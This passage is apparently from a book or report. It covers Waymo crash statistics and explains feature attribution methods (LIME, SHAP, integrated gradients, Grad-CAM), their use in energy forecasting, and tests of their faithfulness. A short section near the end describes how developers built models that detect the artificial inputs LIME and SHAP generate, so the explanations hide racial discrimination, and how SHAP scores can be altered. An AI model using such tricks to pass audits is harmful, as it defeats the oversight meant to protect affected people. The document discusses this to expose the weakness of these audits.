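Robotaxis provide an unusually large test of London's position. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The table shows approximate numbers derived from its results.

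| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and nobody had to explain the networks to establish them. Waymo produced the comparison, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data so that others could check it. An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that driverless Waymos were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas (cited in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*).

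The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so the results do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Car age seems to explain little of the difference. In an insurance study covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Robotaxis can have lower injury figures partly because they have no occupants to injure when they are on their way to a customer. Jang examined 167 driverless crashes up to 2024 and found no passenger in 87 of them. About 28% of the driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. However, these percentages measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Airbags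 also deploy in empty cars, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats are unlikely to account for most of the benefit.

Some harm falls outside Waymo's comparison. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, although that car was not cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison leaves out such crashes because it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. But this case was unusual, and 48 of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind.

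The record is much less informative about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would barely have shown that its rate was no higher than theirs. That rate is national and may not suit city streets, but any similar rate would present the same problem. Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough.

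The same problem arises for serious injuries when the sample is small. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the 3/n rule, its true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. It also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles, so the upper bound there is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

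Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software, because separating the versions would leave too few miles for each. A fault in the latest release could therefore go unnoticed among the miles driven by earlier ones. The totals also include few miles driven in snow, which is rare in all five areas. Waymo evaluates each new release before deployment and uses a safety case, rather than the crash comparison, to justify its decision that the release is safe enough.

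## How feature attribution works

Researchers suspected that chest X-ray networks were relying on metal markers partly because of heat maps. These heat maps are feature attributions for images, with the attribution scores shown as colours. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call attribution one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them.

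Every feature attribution method starts with a finished model and one input to explain. It also needs something to compare that input with. For example, we can only say that temperature added 5 gigawatts to a forecast after deciding what the forecast would have been without the temperature. The methods differ mostly in how they make that comparison.

### LIME

One approach is to change the input many times and see how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which does this and summarizes the results in a small linear model.

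To explain why a network labelled a chest X-ray as pneumonia, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels. It makes thousands of copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the network on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution. For text, LIME removes words instead.

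Formally, LIME looks for the explanation *g* that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the black-box model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which may simply forbid explanations with more than ten patches. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here *z* is an altered copy and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches the copy kept. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original *x* grows. The user chooses the width σ, and a larger σ makes LIME give more weight to distant copies.

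The choice of σ affects the answer. For the toy network's first patient, with breathing rate r = 0.8 and oxygen shortfall s = 0.6, LIME would vary these two numbers slightly instead of greying out patches. Close to this patient the network's score is exactly 4r + 2s − 4, so with a small σ LIME would find coefficients of 4 and 2. With a larger σ, the fit would include cases in which different neurons are active and the slopes are different, so the coefficients would change even though the network and the patient had not.

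LIME works on any model because it only needs to run the model, but it must do so many times, which can be slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation took under three seconds for a model with 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for an image network.

LIME also exposed a shortcut in a text classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The classifier was right only 57% of the time on websites about the same two subjects.

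In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using training photographs in which every wolf appeared with snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group, and being asked the same questions twice may have made some students suspicious, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

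### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's users have to choose the kernel width σ and the complexity penalty by judgement. Shapley values don't require these choices, because they come from a fixed formula for dividing a gain among the players in a cooperative game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. To explain a model, researchers treat its inputs as the players and its output as the gain.

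Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from the temperature and the hour of day. It forecasts 40 gigawatts (GW), its average, with neither input known, 44 GW with only the temperature, 43 GW with only the hour, and 50 GW with both. Feature attribution divides the 10 GW difference between the average and the final forecast between the two inputs. One way to do this is to reveal the inputs one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in the forecast. Each input's credit then depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all the orders.

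| Order | Temperature adds | Hour adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 44 − 40 = 4 GW | 50 − 44 = 6 GW |
| Hour first | 50 − 43 = 7 GW | 43 − 40 = 3 GW |
| Average | 5.5 GW | 4.5 GW |

The shares sum to 10 GW. Temperature alone adds 4 GW and the hour alone adds 3 GW. The other 3 GW appear only when the model has both inputs, and could be from air conditioning that people switch on when it is both hot and late afternoon. The Shapley value splits these 3 GW equally between temperature and the hour.

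For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is how much the output changes when *i* is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. With two inputs, each set gets a weight of one half, as in the table.

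Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares sum to the whole difference, here 10 GW.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always add the same amount get the same share.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the output gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if a forecast is the sum of two models' forecasts, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two models.

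Additivity is convenient for engineers who forecast with hundreds of trees, because they can explain each tree separately and add up the results.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this theory to a class of attribution methods under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They reached the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that an input's share not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

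An earlier method for decision trees violated this requirement. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a tree that assigns a disease risk of 80 to people with both a cough and a fever and 0 to everyone else. A second tree assigns the same risks, except that a cough adds 10. The older method credits each symptom with the change in average risk when the tree checks for it. The first tree checks for fever first, and the cough gets a credit of 40. The second checks for the cough first, and the cough's credit drops to 25, although the cough now matters more. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

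Lundberg and colleagues also described the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the credit. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values, so they are at least plausible.

#### What it means for an input to be unknown

The axioms specify how to divide the 10 GW once the four forecasts are given, but not how to produce those forecasts. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other days and averages the resulting forecasts. According to Sarpong and Commey, how it does this is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation.

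To find the forecast with only the temperature known, the software could average its forecasts over all hours of the day, or only over the hours when that temperature usually occurs. On a hot day, those hours would mostly be in the afternoon, when demand is higher, so the average might be 47 GW instead of 44 GW. If nothing else changed, the shares would become 7 GW for temperature and 3 GW for the hour.

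Researchers disagree about whether it is better to average over all hours or only likely ones. Averaging over all hours follows the model's arithmetic more closely, but it feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as 35°C at four in the morning. Averaging over likely hours avoids these, but it can credit an input that the model ignores if that input is correlated with one it uses. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone reporting Shapley values name the version they used.

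### Why exact Shapley values are expensive

Two inputs required four forecasts. Each additional input doubles the number, so *n* inputs require 2ⁿ. Twenty inputs require about a million forecasts and thirty require about a billion, and each forecast is an average over many runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs.

For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues developed a faster method called TreeSHAP. When the calculation reaches a split on an unknown input, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases took each one. Doing this separately for every set of known inputs takes time proportional to T × L × 2ⁿ, for n inputs and T trees with L leaves each. TreeSHAP goes through each tree only once, recording on the way down what fraction of the sets of each size would reach each branch, which is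 enough to compute the Shapley values. This takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees. For trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs, it replaces a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ with a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

Neural networks have no such structure, so engineers usually estimate the values by sampling. They draw random orderings of the inputs, reveal them one at a time in each ordering, and average what each input adds. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orderings.

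Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the complexity penalty and gives a set of *k* known inputs out of *n* the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With ten inputs, a set of one gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. Nearly empty and nearly full sets get the most weight because they are the most informative about what a single input does. If the regression includes every possible set, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice it uses a sample, so Kernel SHAP is an approximation too.

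### Integrated gradients

With a neural network, engineers can also use its internal arithmetic to calculate gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is how fast the output changes as that input increases. Software can calculate the gradients for all inputs at once, in about the time it takes to run the network a few times.

The slope alone can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so *x* would get no credit for the output, even though it produced all of it. Similarly, wind turbines generate at their maximum above a certain wind speed, so a forecaster who looked only at the slope on a very windy day would conclude that wind did not matter.

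Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. For an image, the baseline can be all black. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline. Software can approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, regardless of the number of input features.

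In the toy example, the baseline is a patient with r = 0 and s = 0, whose score is −1. The toy patient's score is 0.4, so the method divides a difference of 1.4 between the two inputs. For the first 71% of the way from the baseline, the first neuron is off and the slopes are 1 for breathing rate and −1 for oxygen shortfall. For the remaining 29%, the neuron is on and the slopes are 4 and 2. Breathing rate therefore gets 0.8 × (0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 4), or about 1.49, and the shortfall gets about −0.09.

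| Method | Breathing rate | Oxygen shortfall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the patient | 4 | 2 | Not meaningful |
| Shapley value, same baseline | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.49 | −0.09 | 1.4 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The slope describes how a small change would affect this patient's score. Integrated gradients give the oxygen shortfall a negative share because the network has a fault that lowers the estimated risk as the shortfall worsens over part of its range. The Shapley calculation moves the shortfall from 0 to 0.6 in a single step, which skips that part of the range. The negative share would give a reviewer a reason to look for the fault, whereas the Shapley values look sensible.

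### Grad-CAM

Engineers often want to know which region of an image mattered, but scores for individual pixels tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarser map using values from inside the network.

The method suits convolutional networks, which pass many small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns may correspond to parts of objects, such as a wheel or a leg.

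Suppose a network has detected a pedestrian in a road scene. Grad-CAM calculates how the pedestrian score *y* would change if each cell of feature map Aᵏ increased, and averages this over the map's Z cells to get one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

If one map responds to legs and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to lane markings and has a weight of −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets a value of 1.8 and appears bright. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, so it stays dark. The steps are the same for a chest scan, starting from the score for pneumonia. Grad-CAM is far faster than LIME because it needs only one run of the network and part of a backward pass.

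The Grad-CAM map is coarse. In two standard networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 × 14 cells, and the software stretches it to cover the picture. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a distant pedestrian or a small nodule could fit inside one. The smooth colours make the map look more precise than it is. A bright patch shows which area influenced the network's output, but not which feature in that area did. If the patch covers part of a lung, the network may have responded to cloudy tissue or to the edge of a rib. Because Grad-CAM discards negative values, a radiologist also can't see what counted against the diagnosis.

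### What engineers have learned about power-system models

SHAP is the most popular explanation method in the energy sector, according to Hertel, Pütz and colleagues' *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025). SHAP values are signed and use the forecast's units, so an engineer can see, for example, that cold weather added 300 megawatts. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) attributes part of SHAP's popularity to TreeSHAP, as many solar forecasts come from tree models. Beyond forecasting, Kilembe, Hamilton and Papadopoulos, in *Explainable machine learning*, apply SHAP to neural networks that learn how the grid's frequency behaves in different places.

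#### Demand forecasts in Germany

Hertel and colleagues worked with hourly demand data for 2015 to 2019 from TransnetBW, a German transmission operator. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to forecast demand for each hour of the coming week. Each forecast used 2,184 input values, including the previous week's demand, temperatures and calendar information.

Explaining one forecast with ordinary sampling took 4,368,000 runs of the model and about eight minutes. The method used ten random feature orders, each forwards and backwards, with 100 samples to fill in the missing values. It also fed the model impossible inputs, such as a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon.

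Their alternative, SHAPformer, sorts the inputs into 13 groups, one for each of the past seven days of demand and one for each of six other variables. During training, the software hides each group half the time, so the model learns to forecast from whatever remains. Engineers can then leave a group out without inventing values for it. Thirteen groups form only 8,192 combinations, few enough to try them all, and an explanation takes 0.6 seconds. SHAPformer's typical error was 266 megawatts, compared with 263 for an ordinary transformer, but SHAPformer took much longer to train. It also can't explain a model that a utility already has.

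The explanations showed that SHAPformer relied most on the previous week's demand, followed by the day of the week and the hour. They also showed, unexpectedly, that the model had learned to treat low demand as normal for December and raised the forecast for weeks without holidays. For most of the year, it instead started from normal demand and lowered the forecast for holidays. The December forecasts could be accurate either way, so an error figure would not have revealed this. An engineer who knows about it can check how the model handles a December in which factories stay open longer than usual.

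The ordinary transformer was almost equally accurate, but its explanations gave much less credit to past demand and more to the hour and day. Hertel and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models learned different cues. They may be right, but they explained the two models with different methods, which could account for some of the difference.

#### Wind forecasts in the United States

In *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, Southam, Fan and Li (2026) studied a network that predicts a wind site's output for the next 24 hours from the previous 48. They trained it on three years of data from about a dozen sites in Washington, New York, Iowa and Texas and tested it on a later year.

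GradientSHAP is integrated gradients with many baselines instead of one. It draws the baselines from real data and averages the results, so nobody has to define a neutral day of wind. Southam and colleagues used 5,000 baseline samples to explain 300 forecasts. Each forecast used 48 past hours to predict 24 future ones, which gave every input variable 1,152 attributions per forecast, so they summarized the results in charts.

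The latest power reading mattered most for the first seven hours of the forecast. After that, the most important input was the site's identity, a label that contains no information about the current weather. Temperature had very little influence overall. Southam and colleagues interpret the label as standing for terrain and local climate. A simpler reading is that the model stops relying on recent conditions after seven hours and falls back on what is typical for the site. In either case, a company should not expect the model to work at a new wind farm, for which it has learned no label, and could not have discovered this limitation from the average error at the original sites.

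Southam and colleagues nearly missed this result because GradientSHAP at first gave the site label an attribution of zero. The label is a whole number that the network uses to look up a list of learned values, and no gradient passes through a lookup. The researchers fixed this by adding up the gradients of the learned values instead. Anyone who had accepted the first output would have concluded that the network's most important input had no effect.

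#### Vulnerable inputs to optimal power flow

Optimal power flow calculations find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. When a neural network does this calculation, false data could cause it to output bad settings. Engineers have often assumed that the inputs with the largest SHAP values are the ones to protect.

Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, tested that assumption on three standard test grids with 30, 57 and 118 connection points. They pointed out that operators also run software to detect abnormal data, and that tampering with a very influential input may be easy to notice. They therefore ranked inputs by both influence and detectability. They checked this ranking against six others, one for each of six detectors, that ranked inputs by how much damage they could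 do without setting off that detector.

On the largest grid, the 20 inputs with the highest SHAP values included only four or five of the 20 most vulnerable inputs. The combined ranking identified 14 or 15. On the smallest grid, SHAP alone identified one to three of the five most vulnerable inputs, and the combined ranking identified four. A utility that protected its meters in order of SHAP value would have left most of the vulnerable ones exposed. Chowdhury and colleagues used synthetic data and considered each input separately, so the results may not hold for an attack on several meters at once.

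The SHAP values were not wrong here. They measured influence on the output, and the engineers wanted to know about something else.

#### Making the numbers usable

*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* notes that a control-room operator may need to know why tomorrow's forecast is low before committing reserves. Charts of a thousand attributions do little to explain this, and Southam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs expert interpretation and is too complex for routine use.

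*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to make such results easier to use by letting people ask for them in ordinary language. A language model interprets a question such as "Which feature most influences this prediction?" and selects a function, which calculates the SHAP values from the forecasting model. Three energy specialists answered 15 out of 15 test questions correctly with the assistant and 14 out of 15 with a conventional dashboard, and all three said they preferred the assistant. The trial was too small to show that the assistant improves accuracy. The best language model chose the expected functions for 93% or 94% of the test requests. In the remaining cases, an operator might get SHAP values that are correct but answer a different question.

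## Testing whether an attribution is true to the model

GradientSHAP at first attributed none of the wind forecasting model's output to the site label, the model's most important input, and a reader could easily have believed the result. Mistakes like this are hard to catch because nobody has a list of what a network relied on. Researchers therefore change the input, the model or the training data and check whether the attribution is consistent with the effect.

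### Deleting and inserting inputs

A deletion test removes parts of the input in order of their attributed importance, starting with the most important. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) applies one to a network that classifies disturbances in electrical signals. The test replaces one stretch of the signal after another with a neutral signal and records the probability that the network assigns to its original answer. If the attribution is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so the area under the probability curve should be small. An insertion test starts from the neutral signal and restores the most important stretches first, so a faithful attribution should produce a large area.

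*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran both tests on 30 series of sales data. Forecasts worsened faster when the software deleted inputs in the attribution's order than in a random order, and they recovered faster when it restored them in that order. But an attribution can easily do better than a random order and still rank the second most important input tenth.

The tests also need a replacement for the deleted inputs, and this choice can determine which attribution method scores best. Suppose a model computes 10*a* + *b*, and the input is *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 5. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting *b* to zero lowers it by 5, so a good attribution should rank *b* first. If the test instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each input, *a* changes the output by 5 on average and *b* by only 0.5, so a good attribution should rank *a* first.

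Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that for linear models, integrated gradients get the best deletion score with the first kind of replacement and plain gradients with the second. Their ranking of more than 15 methods on an image network also depended heavily on the replacement. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images far outside the range of the training data. A network's response to a few patches on a blank background may reveal little about how it handles a whole photograph.

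One remedy is to retrain the network without the deleted inputs and see how much accuracy it loses. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though one that takes a lot of computation. However, it tests the retrained network rather than the original. If two inputs carry the same information and one is deleted, the retrained network can use the other, so its accuracy will hardly fall even if the original relied entirely on the deleted one.

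Deletion and insertion are still the usual measures. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses both and repeats them with a second kind of replacement, because the scores are known to be sensitive to the choice of replacement.

### Randomizing the model

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers erases what it learned, so an explanation of its output should change completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to heat maps for images, randomizing the layers one after another from the output backwards. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without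 any training.

A second check was to shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network to memorize the shuffled labels. If the heat map for a scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the network connects scans with diagnoses.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers, but the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized many more. The formula multiplies the average slope by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so the map retains features of the input image. A radiologist could therefore mistake the outline of a lung for evidence that the network had learned something about lungs.

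Passing these checks shows only that an attribution depends on the model in some way. The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) designed new tasks with several objects in each image, on which guided backpropagation passed the checks. Sarpong and Commey's summary of published results has no entry for LIME, Kernel SHAP or TreeSHAP, so these checks offer little reassurance about the methods that energy companies use most.

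### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also create a model whose reasoning they partly know. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to some training images of dogs and to test images of ships. As the share of patched dogs rose, the network recognized fewer of the patched ships, which confirmed that it had learned to associate the patch with dogs. Attributions for the patched ships should therefore highlight the patch, and they did so more as the share rose.

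Of these tests, those in which researchers already know the model's shortcut come closest to providing a right answer against which to check an attribution. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined cases where the user doesn't know the shortcut. The methods tested were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that did not use one.

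*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reported more favorable results for some methods. It measured how much the explanations of a model with a shortcut differ from those of a model without one. But a hospital that buys a finished model usually has no shortcut-free version for this comparison.

### A fidelity score of 1.00

Some published scores measure much less than their names suggest. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) trained a neural network to detect power system faults from three currents and three voltages. It was right on 99% of test cases. They explained it with Kernel SHAP, reported a fidelity of 1.00, and concluded that the explanations were faithful and suitable for safety-critical monitoring.

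They calculated fidelity as

1 − [average of (f(x) − φ₀ − Σφᵢ)²] / [variance of f(x)]

where f(x) is the model's output, φ₀ is its average output and φᵢ is the share of input *i*. The score is 1 whenever φ₀ and the shares add up to the output. But SHAP constructs its shares so that they do add up. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for such methods.

In the earlier demand forecast, the Shapley values of 5.5 gigawatts for temperature and 4.5 for the hour would score 1.00, but so would any other pair that adds up to 10, such as −90 and 100. For the fault detector, the check imposes one equation on six numbers, so five of them could have any value. A program that always gave the whole difference to the first current would get a perfect score. It would also do well on the paper's other measure, stability, wherever small changes in the input hardly affected the network's output.

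A low score could still reveal a software error or too few samples, but a high score can't show that the shares are right. Nanduri and colleagues also compared two models that predict how much energy buildings use. SHAP ranked building type first for a neural network and floor area first for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The fidelity scores were 0.998 and 0.999. Both rankings may be correct, because the models differ, but swapping the shares of building type and floor area would not have changed either score.

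### Two inputs that always match

Suppose a substation has two thermometers that always give the same reading. One model outputs the first reading, x₁. Another outputs the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. The two models produce the same output on all real data, so they score the same on any accuracy test that uses past records.

If both thermometers read 100 and the baseline is zero, Shapley values can divide the output between them 100/0 for the first model and 50/50 for the second. Both attributions are faithful because the models differ. If the second thermometer broke and read zero, the first model would still output 100, but the second model would output 50.

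The software computes these shares by giving the models a pair of readings that never occurs, 100 and 0. If it fills in only realistic values, one reading determines the other, and the shares are 50/50 for both models. The attribution for the first model then credits a thermometer that the model ignores. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs the version with unrealistic readings. A planner who only wants to know how much temperature mattered can add the two shares, which total 100 in every case.

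Nanduri and colleagues' building model has a similar problem. It represents building type as four yes-or-no inputs, exactly one of which is "yes". About 94% of the buildings are residential or commercial, so either of those inputs nearly determines the other. The two inputs had almost equal average SHAP values, 2.40 and 2.38, against 0.51 for floor area. These two scores may largely reflect one fact about a building, which the network receives through both inputs.

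### Why attributions can fail on simple questions

People often use an attribution to infer how a model behaves, such as whether its output would rise if an input rose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no better than guessing when the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if the shares add up, as Shapley's efficiency axiom requires. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function.

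An example with a single input illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose two models forecast electricity demand from temperature, and both forecast 50 gigawatts at 0°C and 45 at 20°C. In the first, demand falls steadily as temperature rises. In the second, it falls to 43 at 15°C and then rises as people switch on air conditioning. With 0°C as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution at 20°C to be −5 in both models, even though one more degree would lower the first model's forecast and raise the second's.

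Bilodeau and colleagues generalized this to many inputs. They fix any behaviour near the case in question, then change the model around the baseline, further from that case, until the attribution takes whatever value they choose. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent such models. A model whose output rises near the case can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls there. Somebody who sees only the attribution can't tell the two apart, so if they say "rising" 90% of the time for the first model, they will also say it 90% of the time for the second.

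The theorem covers only some attribution methods, although Sarpong and Commey suggest that it applies to them in general. It also concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to small changes in that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, and a doctor is more likely to ask about a region.

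### When an irrelevant input gets the credit

Shapley values can also rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one, as Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. A set is minimal if removing any input from it would break that guarantee. They found the misranked cases by searching through simple yes-or-no functions.

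Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, x₁ is 1, which makes the output 1 whatever the value of x₂. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Revealing x₁ first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25, and x₂ then adds nothing. Revealing x₂ first raises it to 1.25, a gain of 0.5, and x₁ then lowers it by 0.25. Averaged over both orders, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 0.25, even though x₁ alone determines the output in this row.

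The arithmetic is correct. Someone who knew only that x₂ was 1 would expect a higher output, and the Shapley value measures that change in expectation. But an engineer who used the ranking to find which sensor had caused an alarm would check the wrong one.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial evidence of the same problem in publicly available classifiers, and Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models that also have it. Both findings address the possible objection that the functions above are artificial. Létoffé and colleagues also propose a different score, which replaces the average output with 1 if the known inputs guarantee the output and 0 if they do not. This score gives x₁ all the credit in the example. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, focusing on the top five inputs. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged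 from 0 to 0.84. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially unrelated, which is fair for most of the datasets but not all. For complex networks, their software checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it could miss a rare exception.

### Disagreement and manipulation

By the early 2020s, practitioners had noticed that different methods often explain the same output differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could deliberately fool LIME and SHAP. They built models that discriminated by race on real cases but produced harmless outputs when they detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate.

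Sarpong and Commey later traced many of the disagreements between attribution methods to the choice of baseline, the way of filling in missing inputs and similar assumptions, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Tests of faithfulness can't easily settle which method to use, because a method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another.

Manipulation has turned out to be simpler than Slack's method suggested. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that a developer can change SHAP scores by altering the model's outputs for inputs that have no bearing on the case. In the two-input example, if the last two outputs were both 0 instead of 1.5 and −0.5, x₁ would score 0.5 and x₂ would score 0, although the model would treat the case in the first row as before. A SHAP chart is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a vendor who controls the model.

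### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For example, a reviewer can try a range of values to see whether a larger oxygen shortfall ever lowers the toy network's risk estimate, and can find the network's fault this way without any attribution.

The cost depends on the question. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and can rule out very sudden jumps in the output. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives the chance of detecting this with *n* random trials as

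1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the 1% change in output, δ is the 5% change in input and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, here 1. Five trials give a 92% chance. For ten inputs that may vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a similar chance takes about 20,000 trials. That is still affordable for most models, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Real networks can also change much faster than this example assumes. And the reviewer has to think of the question first.

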